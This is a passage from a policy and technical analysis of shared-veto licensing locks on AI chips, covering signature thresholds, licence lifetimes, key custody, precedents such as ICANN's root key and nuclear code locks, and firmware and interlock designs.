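Scher and colleagues instead include as few parties as possible, arguing that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to consent to changes. Their draft treaty starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every new measure. The council can invite other states to join its debates, but they get no veto. Training runs in the monitored range follow a 2-of-2 rule that relies on people instead of chips, with an American and a Chinese inspector each having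 to approve in writing at the site before work begins.

The main alternative to consensus is a supermajority, with votes weighted by importance. Aarne and Petrie think that even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to demand a vote. However, a majority could write a rule that looks neutral but targets one state, for example by slowing a type of chip or model that mainly that state uses. They therefore expect major states to hold out for a veto. They also think some might prefer a supermajority because it could stop one state from becoming too powerful, and that states might accept the risk if they cannot tell which of them will be outvoted.

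In the running example, a 2-of-3 rule would let B and C change the rules on A's chips, so A would probably refuse to join. B and C also have reason to be wary, because A could change the rules for either of them by winning over the other. Requiring all three to agree to rule changes seems to be the only option that all of them could accept.

Scher and colleagues offer a partial remedy for its main weakness, that the least cautious bloc can block a new restriction. In their treaty, the head of a technical body can change training thresholds, limits on cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either council member can veto it. Chips could support something similar by accepting one official's signature for a temporary restriction. The blocs would have to prevent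 the official from reissuing it every month.

### Lifetimes and extensions

A chip's response to missing signatures matters as much as k. Under Aarne and Petrie's three-month lifetime for rules, a chip locks down when its own clock shows that the rules have expired.

The deadline is meant to make sure that everybody moves to the new rules. Without one, owners could be asked to prove which version they are running, under threat of retaliation, but Aarne and Petrie point out two ways to cheat. If chips can return to an earlier version, A could install the new rules, prove it had done so and then switch back. If they cannot, A could wait until B and C had installed the new rules, and would then be the only bloc still able to do what those rules forbid.

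A shorter lifetime also makes a refusal take effect sooner. If B stops signing just after a three-month renewal, A has three months left. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips takes 17 days, as worked out earlier, so A could finish five more such runs before the lockdown. With Buterin's weekly signatures, the lockdown would interrupt the first one. Dalrymple wants rules that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency.

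But a short lifetime also gives B and C more chances to make demands, and leaves less time to settle a dispute before the chips stop. Aarne and Petrie would let each update set its own lifetime. The first versions might last a month, so engineers could fix bugs quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

If a failed negotiation locks down every chip, any approver can demand excessive concessions. The danger would be greatest if that approver had already freed its own chips from the lock. Hence Aarne and Petrie's proposal to let a fraction of the approvers extend the current rules. With three approvers, the choices are:

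- **One signature extends the rules.** All three blocs must refuse to cause a lockdown, so A can always keep the old rules going.
- **Two signatures extend them.** Two blocs can cause a lockdown together, and B and C might use this against A, or A and B against C.
- **Three signatures extend them.** Any bloc can cause a lockdown alone, so the extension adds nothing.

With the first option, B and C can still veto looser rules but can no longer stop A. Their signatures then matter only if the current rules restrict A.

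### Signing twice in secret

Making the rules easy to extend gives blocs another way to cheat. Suppose all three blocs discover a new danger and sign a stricter update. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, A can also secretly sign an extension and use it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

Aarne and Petrie's simplest remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. Every bloc has already signed the update, so any bloc that signs the extension has signed both. If an extension needs two signatures, A must find an accomplice. If it needs three, every bloc must take part, so none can be deceived. But each added signature also makes a lockdown easier to cause, so the blocs have to decide whether they are more afraid of a secret extension or of a bloc that threatens a lockdown to get its way.

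They could also have chips report which version they are running, and build the chips so that they cannot return to an older one. A could then claim that several thousand chips were lost in transit and so could not report, when they were really in a secret data centre.

A third remedy is to restrict the signing itself. Each bloc would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates every update it signs and will not sign two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Petrie and Aarne explain in their companion paper that a signature proves that a state signed something, but proving that it did not sign would require evidence from every device that holds its key. If A had hidden a copy of its key outside the processor, the numbering or dating would not help.

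Publishing the signatures might work better. Buterin suggests that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. He wants to prevent signatures from being targeted at particular devices, but this check would also block a secret extension. B and C would see any published extension and could respond at once.

### A deadlock over a shared model

Suppose B announces that it will not sign the next renewal unless A gives it access to A's newest model. C has no complaint of its own. The licences and rules expire in three months, and A does not want to share.

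| Rule in force | What happens if B refuses | What B can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One signature licenses a chip | A licenses its own chips | Nothing |
| Two signatures license a chip | A asks C to sign | Nothing, unless C joins the refusal |
| Three signatures license a chip | A's chips stop when their licences expire | Anything that costs A less than the shutdown |
| Three signatures change the rules, one extends them | A extends the old rules | Only a price for looser rules |
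| Three signatures change the rules, two extend them | A asks C to extend the old rules | Only a price for looser rules, unless C joins the refusal |

The result depends strongly on how many signatures are needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would lose 100 from a shutdown and 20 from sharing the model. If all three states must sign and B refuses to unless A shares the model, A does better by sharing. But B could just as well demand a concession that A values at 90, because B's leverage depends on how much a shutdown would hurt A, not on the size of B's complaint. If C made the same demand, A would lose 180 by agreeing to both, so it would rather accept the shutdown or work on breaking the lock.

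With k = 2, A has the stronger bargaining position because it needs only one more signature, and B and C compete to provide it. If B asks for the model, C can ask for half as much, and A might escape its promise to both by doing one of them a small favour. B and C could agree beforehand to refuse together, but A could then offer either of them something to break that agreement. A 2-of-3 rule is therefore a weak way to bind a rich leader.

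Whether B's refusal is the intended use of the lock or extortion depends on what A promised. If the agreement gives B access to A's newest model and A has withheld it, B is using the veto as intended. If A has kept every promise and B now demands the model's weights (the learned numbers that would let B run it independently) or A's support in an unrelated border dispute, B is extorting A. Many real disputes would fall in between. A might offer a weakened version of the model and claim that the full one was too dangerous to share, and both sides could sincerely believe the other was in breach.

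A chip cannot distinguish these cases, because it can detect that a signature is missing but not why. In *Resourced Authority*, too, the chips can record which model ran and how much computation it used, but people have to decide whether the model did harm. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a process for resolving disputes, partly so that members use forceful measures against one another less often. The three blocs could likewise agree that nobody may withhold a signature until a panel has found a breach.

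However, the panel could not make B sign, because B holds its own key. A more robust version would let any two blocs extend the old rules and licences once, for one licence lifetime, while the panel deliberates, and would require all three signatures after that. B could then no longer create a sudden crisis by refusing to sign, but it would keep its leverage in a serious dispute because A and C could delay it by only three months.

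### Limiting what later rules can do

The blocs could also try to rule out some abuses in advance. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to restrict all later updates irreversibly, so that governments could credibly promise never to use the chips for certain purposes. He also wants every policy that limits a chip's use to be public, with no secret way to shut an owner down.

Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. The chip would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor". It would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, so any mistake in that layer would be permanent. Aarne and Petrie add that the most useful limits are the hardest to express. No one knows how to write a test that a chip could use to decide whether a rule unfairly disadvantages a particular state. Even if the technology worked,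 the states that control the rules might prefer not to restrict themselves.

A limit on the number of signatures looks much easier, since a chip can count them. The bottom layer could permanently require three signatures for every rule change, but the blocs would then have no way to adapt if C broke up or a fourth power emerged.

Another limit that Aarne and Petrie consider more feasible is a ratchet, which allows rules only to loosen. The blocs could create one by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could force A to install a security fix.

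Whether a ratchet helps B and C depends on how strict the first rules are. If they are permissive, A already has what it needs and can ignore every later update. If they are very strict, A needs B's and C's signatures each time it wants them loosened. Aarne and Petrie imagine a strict start after a major AI incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure of its extent. The first rules might ban all computations above a moderate size, and the blocs could then add exceptions one by one. This arrangement would gradually weaken, because better algorithms would make smaller computations dangerous too and the blocs could not lower the limit.

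States that will not accept a foreign key on their chips have a milder option, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. Each state locks its own chips to certain rules that even it cannot remove for a fixed time, and proves to the others that it has done so. The states also promise to renew well before the old commitment runs out, so if A failed to renew on time, B and C would have warning while A was still bound. Once the commitment expired, A would be free, so this option suits rivals of roughly equal strength better than a leader whose advantage keeps growing.

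### The argument over the veto

Most of the refinements Aarne and Petrie propose would weaken the veto, but the two also consider keeping it in full. If any approver can halt the whole industry, AI development continues only with the consent of all the major powers. That may be a reasonable requirement for a technology that could threaten everyone's survival. They think limiting the veto to research chips would make this requirement more workable.

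One objection is that three governments do not speak for everyone whom AI will affect. The collective seat would help a little, but the better reply is probably that without a lock, A alone or a few companies in A would decide, which is worse.

The more serious objection is that a veto meant to spread power also concentrates it in each holder, as Sastry and colleagues warn. Under a 3-of-3 rule, B's government gains power over every large laboratory in A, though A's citizens never elected it. Sastry and colleagues list ways central control of computing could go wrong, including companies capturing the regulator and governments using their control to suppress dissent. Such abuses could occur under any of the three governments that hold a veto.

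A single refusal does not let B run A's chips or choose A's research projects, but a refusal that comes with conditions works much like an order, as the deadlock over the shared model shows. Defenders of the veto can answer that B can only refuse, and that A has the same power over B, but this is convincing only if something limits the conditions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could write into their laws or constitutions that they will use the system only against genuine threats to international security. That might reassure A, but only if B's government respects its own courts.

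Requiring more signatures also raises the risk of paralysis. Suppose renewals come every three months, and each approver independently has a 1 in 20 chance of refusing each time. The chance of at least one refusal in a year is 46 per cent with three approvers and 87 per cent with ten. The calculation is crude, because real refusals would be linked, and a state that would suffer from a shutdown has good reason to avoid one. But it shows how quickly the risk grows with extra vetoes, and why smaller states should share a single seat.

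Buterin replies to such worries that the ability to pause does little harm to developers until somebody uses it. This is truer of an emergency brake that everyone hopes never to use than of a bargaining tool. If the veto were a bargaining tool, A would have to plan every large project around a possible refusal by B or C, and might make concessions rather than risk one. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, using the controls only for harms that governments must prevent because punishment afterwards would come too late, and regularly reviewing which technology they cover. For the three blocs, this suggests a unanimous rule for A's research chips and a much looser one for everything else.

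## Issuing licences and keeping the keys

If the blocs agree to require three signatures for A's research chips, B and C must keep signing for years with keys that A has a strong incentive to copy. If officials in C cannot reach their key during a flood or a coup, chips will shut down even though nobody intended it.

Two published designs use offline licensing, in which the chip checks the licence itself without an internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that makers might add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence applies to one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches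 for AI Compute*, proposes security blocks, small circuits repeated thousands of times across a chip. Each block stops some essential logic from working unless the block has a valid licence.

Companies already sell permission to use hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, but the seller issues those licences alone.

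### One licence from request to halt

With three signatories in place of a single authority, a licence for a security block would go through these steps:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance is zero, so the block refuses to do its part of the chip's work.
2. The block generates a random one-time number, called a nonce, and the chip passes it to the owner.
3. The owner sends the nonce to A, B and C. Each bloc that approves signs a licence containing that nonce.
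4. The owner returns the signed licence to the block, which checks the nonce and the signatures.
5. If everything matches, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and starts working.
6. The allowance drops by one with each operation. At zero the block halts, unless another licence has arrived.

The owner's network can lose or delay these messages, but it cannot forge a licence.

For step 4, the block could use the k-of-n check that Petrie and Aarne wrote for firmware. Three further details of their sample code matter more for licences. The code hashes the message once and tests every signature against that hash, so A cannot combine B's signature on a one-hour licence with C's signature on a one-day licence. It counts a signer only after the signature passes, so a forgery in B's name does not use up B's place. And it returns "no" unless it has counted k signers, even when it receives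 no signatures.

### Why the switch defaults to off

As an earlier section explained, an owner can shield a chip from any stop signal, so the chip has to stop when it receives no messages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* compares this to a dead man's switch, the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. If A cuts the cable, jams the radio or moves the chips to a bunker, the chips only stop sooner.

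For the same reason, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To keep the allowance through a shutdown, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot. With ordinary memory, A could save a copy of a full allowance and restore it each time it ran out.

A drawback is that accidental faults also stop chips. Suppose a power cut hits A's 200,000-chip cluster and each chip has 1,000 security blocks. The blocks will then produce 200 million new nonces, and the cluster will stay idle until A, B and C have all responded. B and C would need to staff their signing offices day and night. They could also hurt A by replying slowly, without openly refusing, so the agreement should probably set a deadline for replies.

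### How a one-time number stops reuse

Each licence works only on the block that is waiting for its exact number, the nonce, so A cannot save one valid licence and reuse it on the same block for ever.

A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips each receive two licences a day for five years, the total is 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches one of them is about 10^-26. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses the same inputs but gives a total of 36 trillion, about ten times too high, and so puts the chance at about 10^-25. If A kept all 3.65 trillion licences and made all one billion blocks generate a new nonce every second, it would wait about three billion years for a match.

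This assumes that the numbers are random. If A could disturb the generator so that it repeated a number, one licence might work many times. The paper suggests mixing several sources of randomness, and giving some blocks a nonce made from a fixed ID and a counter. The counter would burn a one-way fuse for each licence, so daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 fuses.

A random nonce also does not identify the chip that produced it. These blocks contain no secrets, which leaves A nothing to extract but also lets A pass off one chip's nonce as another's. B and C would know how many blocks they had licensed but not where those blocks were. Petrie's earlier design avoids this by putting the chip's ID number in the licence.

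A could also hoard licences, because each one adds to a chip's allowance. It could leave 200,000 chips switched on but idle for 17 days while collecting licences for them. If B then refused to sign more, those chips would already hold enough allowance for a 17-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Petrie suggests requiring chips to prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones. Capping the allowance each block can store at, say, one day's worth seems simpler.

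### Three ways to sign jointly

The blocs could each sign separately, or they could share one private key. Threshold signing would let them sign with a shared key without ever putting the whole key together. Alternatively, they could split the key, then bring their shares together to rebuild it inside a machine and sign with it.

| Method | What a valid licence reveals | What the chip stores | How the blocs replace a signatory |
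|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Which blocs signed | Three public keys and the number k | They change the list on every chip |
| Threshold signing | That enough blocs took part | One public key | They deal out new shares and leave the chips alone |
| Split key | That somebody had the whole key | One public key | They deal out new shares, but anyone who copied the whole key still has it |

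A split key is unsuitable for routine licences, because whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the key could copy it and would then no longer need the other blocs. The method makes more sense for backups, which the blocs hope never to open.

With threshold signing, the blocs could replace a signatory even if the makers built the public keys permanently into the circuit, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes in order to prevent tampering. They could give the new member a share of the same key, whereas separate signatures would make replacement impossible. But the old shares would still work together. If D replaced C, then A, B and C could sign without D by using their old shares. D's veto would depend on at least one of them having deleted its old share, which D could not verify.

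Threshold signatures also hide who signed. This makes no difference under a 3-of-3 rule, but under 2-of-3, C could find a licence it had never approved and be unable to prove whether A or B had helped sign it. The chips could not detect the value of k either, because the rule would exist only in how the blocs had divided the key.

The threshold schemes already in use produce older types of signature, such as ECDSA and Schnorr, according to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026). Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures meant to survive quantum computers, but threshold schemes for these are less mature. Keys for ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant standard in the United States, are harder to split among several parties. Kao explains in *TALUS* (2026) that an ML-DSA signer makes repeated attempts and discards those that fail a test involving the secret key. When the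 key is split, the parties have to run this test jointly, which has meant several rounds of messages. The US standards agency NIST is collecting reference designs for threshold schemes, but in October 2026 it was still hearing preview talks.

A combination looks best for the three blocs. The chips would store one public key per bloc, so everyone could see who had signed. Several offices within each bloc would share its key through threshold signing, so no official acting alone could sign with the key or lose it. Kao notes that the resulting signature can look like an ordinary one, so the chips could check B's signature without any information about how B's offices share the key.

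### Twenty-three thousand licences a second

In the security-block design, if each of a million chips has 1,000 blocks and each block needs two licences a day, the blocs must issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Under a 3-of-3 rule, each bloc has to sign all of them.

The smallest standard ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, according to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026). Three signatures on every licence would come to about 15 terabytes a day in total, or 15 megabytes per chip, which is manageable for a data centre.

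No official can consider 23,000 requests a second, so B's signatures would have to come from an automatic system. To refuse, B would have to tell that system to stop. The key would also have to be kept on machines that are always on and take requests from outside, where a thief has a much better chance of reaching it than in a vault that officials open four times a year.

Issuing one licence per chip per month would cut the load 60,000-fold, to about one licence every 2.6 seconds. But A could then keep computing for up to a month after a refusal, long enough to finish the 17-day run.

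Batching could keep the licences short without the load. The following scheme illustrates how, though none of the chip designs above works it out. Twice a day, computers gather the nonces from all one billion blocks. They hash the nonces in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains, which takes 30 levels. Each bloc signs only that final hash. Every block then receives the three signatures and the 30 neighbouring hashes it needs to recompute the path from its own nonce to the final hash. If its result matches the signed hash, its nonce was in the batch.

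Each bloc would then sign twice a day, which is slow enough for people to take part. The main drawbacks are that chips would need extra circuitry for the hashing and that any chip restarting between batches would have to wait, though the blocs could run small extra batches for these chips. A mistake would also matter more, because one signature would cover every chip. Before signing, B would have to check that the batch contained no more nonces than the agreement allowed.

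This fits a division that *Resourced Authority* recommends, in which people take their time deciding on licences online and the chip quickly meters its own work offline. Nothing the chip does from moment to moment should depend on reaching those people.

### Theft, loss and coercion

Each bloc would keep its private key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without exposing the key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends these modules along with guarded sites, encrypted backups in several places, and a rule that a quorum of independent parties must approve each use of the key. It also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all.

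Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes it more likely that lost keys will stop the chips. Suppose, with invented odds, that in a given year A's spies have a 1 in 100 chance of stealing B's key and the same chance of stealing C's. Under a 3-of-3 rule A needs both keys, so its chance of escaping the others' veto is 1 in 10,000. Under 2-of-3 it needs only one, which raises the chance to about 1 in 50. Suppose also that each of the three keys has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost for good. Under 3-of-3, losing any one key stops every chip, which has about a 3 in 100 chance of happening. Under 2-of-3 it takes two losses, and the chance falls to about 3 in 10,000.

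A unanimous rule therefore makes good backups essential, even though every backup gives a thief another target. If B splits its key so that any three of five offices can sign together, it can still sign after losing two offices, while a thief would have to rob three. B could also replace the shares every few months, so that a thief could not slowly collect enough of them over several years.

A thief could also bypass the signatories by stealing the key that a chip's maker uses to sign firmware. Petrie warns that this key needs the same protection. An insider at the maker could do similar damage by slipping a backdoor into an official version of the firmware.

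Someone could also destroy a key deliberately. If the public keys are permanent and C wipes its private key and all the backups, nobody, including C, can reverse C's refusal. C might threaten this to deter an invasion, because A would then gain nothing by capturing the vault. But an extremist group could also destroy the key without C's consent. The blocs might want a way to replace a lost key after a long delay if the remaining signatories approve, but A and B could abuse it to remove C by claiming that C's key was gone.

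Coercion is harder to deal with, because a security module cannot detect whether an official is acting under threat. Spreading B's shares among officials in different cities and institutions protects against blackmail of a few people. It would not help if A threatened B's whole government, because the keys can preserve B's leverage only while B can still refuse. By assumption, A may one day be strong enough to make such a threat.

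### Sealed data centres and the licence period

Some data centres have no outside network connection, often to protect valuable models from theft. Petrie's numbered licences suit these sites well. The owner can send a list of chip IDs to the signatories once, by email if necessary, and the licences can then come in through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne suggest using diodes to renew licences often without opening a path for data to leave.

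Random nonces have to be sent out of the data centre. A thousand of them take up 16 kilobytes per chip, or 3.2 gigabytes for 200,000 chips. A might worry that stolen data could easily be hidden among random-looking numbers. Batching the nonces in a hash tree inside the data centre would reduce the outgoing message to one 32-byte hash. B and C could not tell from that hash how many nonces it covered, but the blocks could reject any path longer than 28 hashes. This would limit a batch to about 268 million nonces, enough for 268,000 chips.

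O'Gara and colleagues list the size of a licence's allowance as an open question. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that a licence should last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or send licences by satellite or courier. Licences may sometimes have to last longer, because Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare one-way fuses to record used licences. A hundred fuses over five years would allow one licence every 18 days, so A could just complete its 17-day run after a refusal.

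For the research chips, a licence lasting about a week seems a reasonable compromise. It would outlast most technical failures, and a refusal to renew it would still interrupt the run before it was half finished.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of joint key-keeping protects the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Computers can check these translations through a chain of signatures that begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages this key through an affiliate. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff can activate the security module that holds the key only with the credentials of three out of seven outsiders, who come from separate organisations unconnected to ICANN. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares, which outsiders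 also hold. The signing sessions, known as ceremonies, follow a script, and ICANN streams them live.

Two ceremonies in 2020 tested these rules. The day before the February ceremony, a safe at the site in El Segundo, California, would not open. ICANN had a complete replica of the site in Virginia (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*) but chose to repair the safe. A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020), and the ceremony took place about three days late.

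Then the pandemic kept the outsiders at home. Without another ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July, according to Domain Incite (2020). Four of the outsiders therefore sent ICANN's staff the keys to their safe deposit boxes, and the staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff produced enough signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three.

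These were sensible responses, but they show how much the outsiders rely on ICANN's good faith. The credentials stay at ICANN's site, and the outsiders carry only the keys to the boxes. The policy prescribes the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card. An organisation that can have a safe drilled open could presumably have a deposit box drilled too. ICANN has no wish to do so, because the root key is useful only while people trust it, and drilling in secret would destroy that trust. If A were dominant, it would have much less to lose, so B and C should keep their credentials on their own soil and never let A's staff stand in for them.

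Signing ahead would also be riskier for the blocs. With random nonces, B and C cannot sign nine months of licences in advance, because the blocks have not yet generated the nonces. They could only grant a much larger allowance, which A could then use whatever happened next. With Petrie's numbered licences, they could sign ahead and release the licences one at a time. ICANN's policy for emergencies similarly has staff hold back signatures made far in advance until closer to the time of use.

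ICANN planned to replace the root key every three years but has done so only twice, in 2018 and 2026. The second replacement began in 2024, and by July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the systems that report their status had adopted the new key, according to ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October. Four days later it said the switch had gone to plan but that some systems had reported problems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. If 5 per cent of the million locked chips missed a change of key, 50,000 chips would either stop working or keep accepting the old key, which would leave them open to anyone who had stolen it.

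### American warheads in allied hands

The United States also used permissive action links, or code locks, on nuclear weapons that allied forces were meant to deliver, an arrangement closer to the shared veto.

Dual keys came before the code locks. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike. Other allied units had weaker controls. In late 1960, members of a US congressional committee toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs attached, in some cases guarded by one American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 committed the United States to installing permissive links on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American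 or allied troops would use them.

The locks made it much harder for an ally to use a bomb in its possession, but no one expected them to hold for ever. Given enough time, a capable state could dismantle the bomb and use the nuclear material in a weapon of its own. The locks gave American forces time to recover or destroy the bomb.

In that case the stronger state held the codes, and the weaker state had the locked weapons on its soil. An ally that broke the lock would have turned its protector into an enemy. The shared veto reverses these positions, because B and C would hold the keys to hardware inside the strongest state and would have no troops nearby to take it back. A would also have a million chips to practise on, so it could ruin thousands of them while learning to defeat the lock and still have plenty left. B and C do have one advantage, because A would have to unlock many thousands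 of chips and keep them running for weeks to train a frontier model, whereas a single failure to secure a bomb could be a catastrophe.

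## Building the lock into the chip

The blocs now have rules, signatures and keys, but they still need a mechanism that checks each licence and stops the chip when the last one runs out. Researchers have published three detailed designs. One changes only the chip's firmware, another adds a separate processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip, and the third scatters thousands of small locks through the chip's circuitry. Designs that would be harder for A to defeat generally need more help from the chip's maker and would take longer to be ready.

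### A lock made only of firmware

The quickest option is offline licensing through a firmware update. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, kept this design simple so that makers could add it to chips they had already sold. The design relies on three security features. Firmware verification lets the chip start only if the maker has signed its firmware, so the owner cannot load an altered version without the lock. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that lacks the lock, because the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept and that number can only rise. Secure memory records the licences the chip has used. It keeps its contents without power, and the owner cannot easily rewrite it.

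NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure memory, so Petrie concludes that the H100 has everything the design needs, though perhaps with little secure memory to spare.

The firmware contains the code that checks licences, a meter that counts clock cycles, and the signatories' public keys. The code accepts a licence only if the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has already used. An owner might tamper with the signals that feed the meter, so Petrie suggests taking several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they differ.

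The keys are in the firmware file, and only the maker's signature on that file stops A from swapping them for its own. This is convenient for an export control, because the maker usually answers to the government that issues the licences, but it is a serious problem for a shared veto. If the maker is based in A, A's government could order it to sign a new version without B's and C's keys, and every chip would accept that version. To prevent this, the check at start-up would have to require the blocs' signatures as well as the maker's. But that check normally begins in code that the maker builds into the chip and no update can change. Existing chips could therefore get a lock controlled by one government fairly quickly, but probably not one controlled by three.

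Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. In the best case, the lock could reach new chips and those already sold within a year. Petrie compares the work with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, which had to detect a particular kind of computation, whereas a licence check only has to count.

However, outsiders cannot do this work alone, because the chip designs are secret and the chips accept only firmware that the maker has signed, so Petrie's estimated year of work would begin only once a maker decided to cooperate. In 2025, a year after that estimate, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research from an organisation that advises donors, still listed as an open question whether offline licensing could run on NVIDIA's leading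 chips. Once the maker had released the update, owners would have to install it. Governments could compel them to, or make it a condition of buying more chips, and each chip could prove that the update was installed by signing a report of its stored version number.

A single flawed firmware release could undo the lock, as could theft or misuse of the maker's signing key. A chip accepts any signed version at or above its stored minimum, so A could keep its chips on the flawed release and ignore the repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, which would force A to install the repair before using its next licence. This would not help if the flaw already let A run chips without licences.

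Finally, an attacker can disturb the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. The check can then wrongly pass if the chip has no protection against this.

### A separate processor beside the chip

FlexHEG moves the checking from the AI chip to a separate secure processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the interim report mentioned in the first section, proposed enclosing each AI chip, its memory and a small secure processor in a tamper-proof case. The secure processor, which later papers call the guarantee processor, would sit between the chip and the outside world.

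The guarantee processor can be small, simple and open to inspection, unlike a leading AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and contains many of its maker's trade secrets. Because the processor runs general-purpose code, the blocs could give it new rules later, and it could support the cluster certificates and operation counts described earlier. The other two designs, the firmware lock and the off-switch, can only ration a chip's work.

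Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. That is about half a per cent of the chip's own computing power. They consider several places to put it:

- **On the AI chip.** NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores each, and some of these have access to everything on the chip. Signals that never leave the chip are hard to tamper with, but the maker has to do the work, and rivals would struggle to audit a proprietary chip.
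- **In the memory.** All leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and its makers are trying to add processing to it. A guarantee processor there could read a model's state directly and might suit many types of chip, but it depends on memory products that are still in development.
- **In the network card.** This card connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace it with another company's version.
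- **On the server's management board.** This part is the easiest to swap without disturbing the AI chip. It is not on the main data path, however, so A could more easily feed it false readings.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an extra component should raise costs by no more than 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances. They think owners might accept 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues implies a price of about $31,000 per H100, so a million would cost roughly $31 billion. Applied to the chips alone, these limits come to between $300 million and $6 billion.

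### Controlling everything that enters and leaves

A guarantee processor that only takes measurements depends on those measurements being accurate. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then inspect, encrypt or block the data without knowing how the chip works inside. If B and C withhold their signatures, the interlock can stop passing data to the chip, leaving it with nothing to train on.

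The interlock must keep up with the chip, and how much traffic it handles depends heavily on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's computing power needed to encrypt and authenticate the data on each of three links. They assume about 75 operations per byte, multiply by the link's data rate and divide by the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second.

| Link | Data rate | Share of computing power |
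|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | About 11 per cent |
| NVLink, the fast connection between nearby chips | 900 gigabytes a second | About 3 per cent |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | About 0.5 per cent |

The printed calculation for PCIe repeats the memory's data rate by mistake, but its result of 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 gigabytes. If the AI chips had to do this work themselves, A's 17-day run would take about half a day longer with NVLink encryption and about two days longer with memory encryption.

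Dedicated circuits could take over most of this burden, and they are now reaching the market. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system announced in January 2026, encrypts all links among its 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. This protects customers' data from outsiders. A flexHEG would use similar encryption to restrict the customer, by giving the keys only to chips that the blocs had approved to work together.

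Encryption is only part of the overhead. Ansari calls it an open engineering question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's estimates do not settle it, because they leave out delays and the overhead of the checks themselves. If the interlock could not keep up, it could secretly authenticate a random sample of the traffic instead. That would add much less overhead, but the data would no longer be confidential and A would have some chance of altering it unnoticed.

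The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. If A takes over one, A controls everything that processor's AI chip does. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so A would also get the keys of every chip that sends data to the compromised processor. A could use them to read those chips' messages or forge new ones.

### Replacing the network card

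Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for engineers outside the chip makers to build an interlock. Amazon already plans to use its own cards in NVIDIA's rack systems, and its Nitro system relies on a card to keep different customers' work apart. Modern cards can carry 800 gigabits a second and have built-in encryption and general-purpose processors. A modified card could enforce the cluster certificates described earlier and read the AI chip's memory to check the chip's workload.

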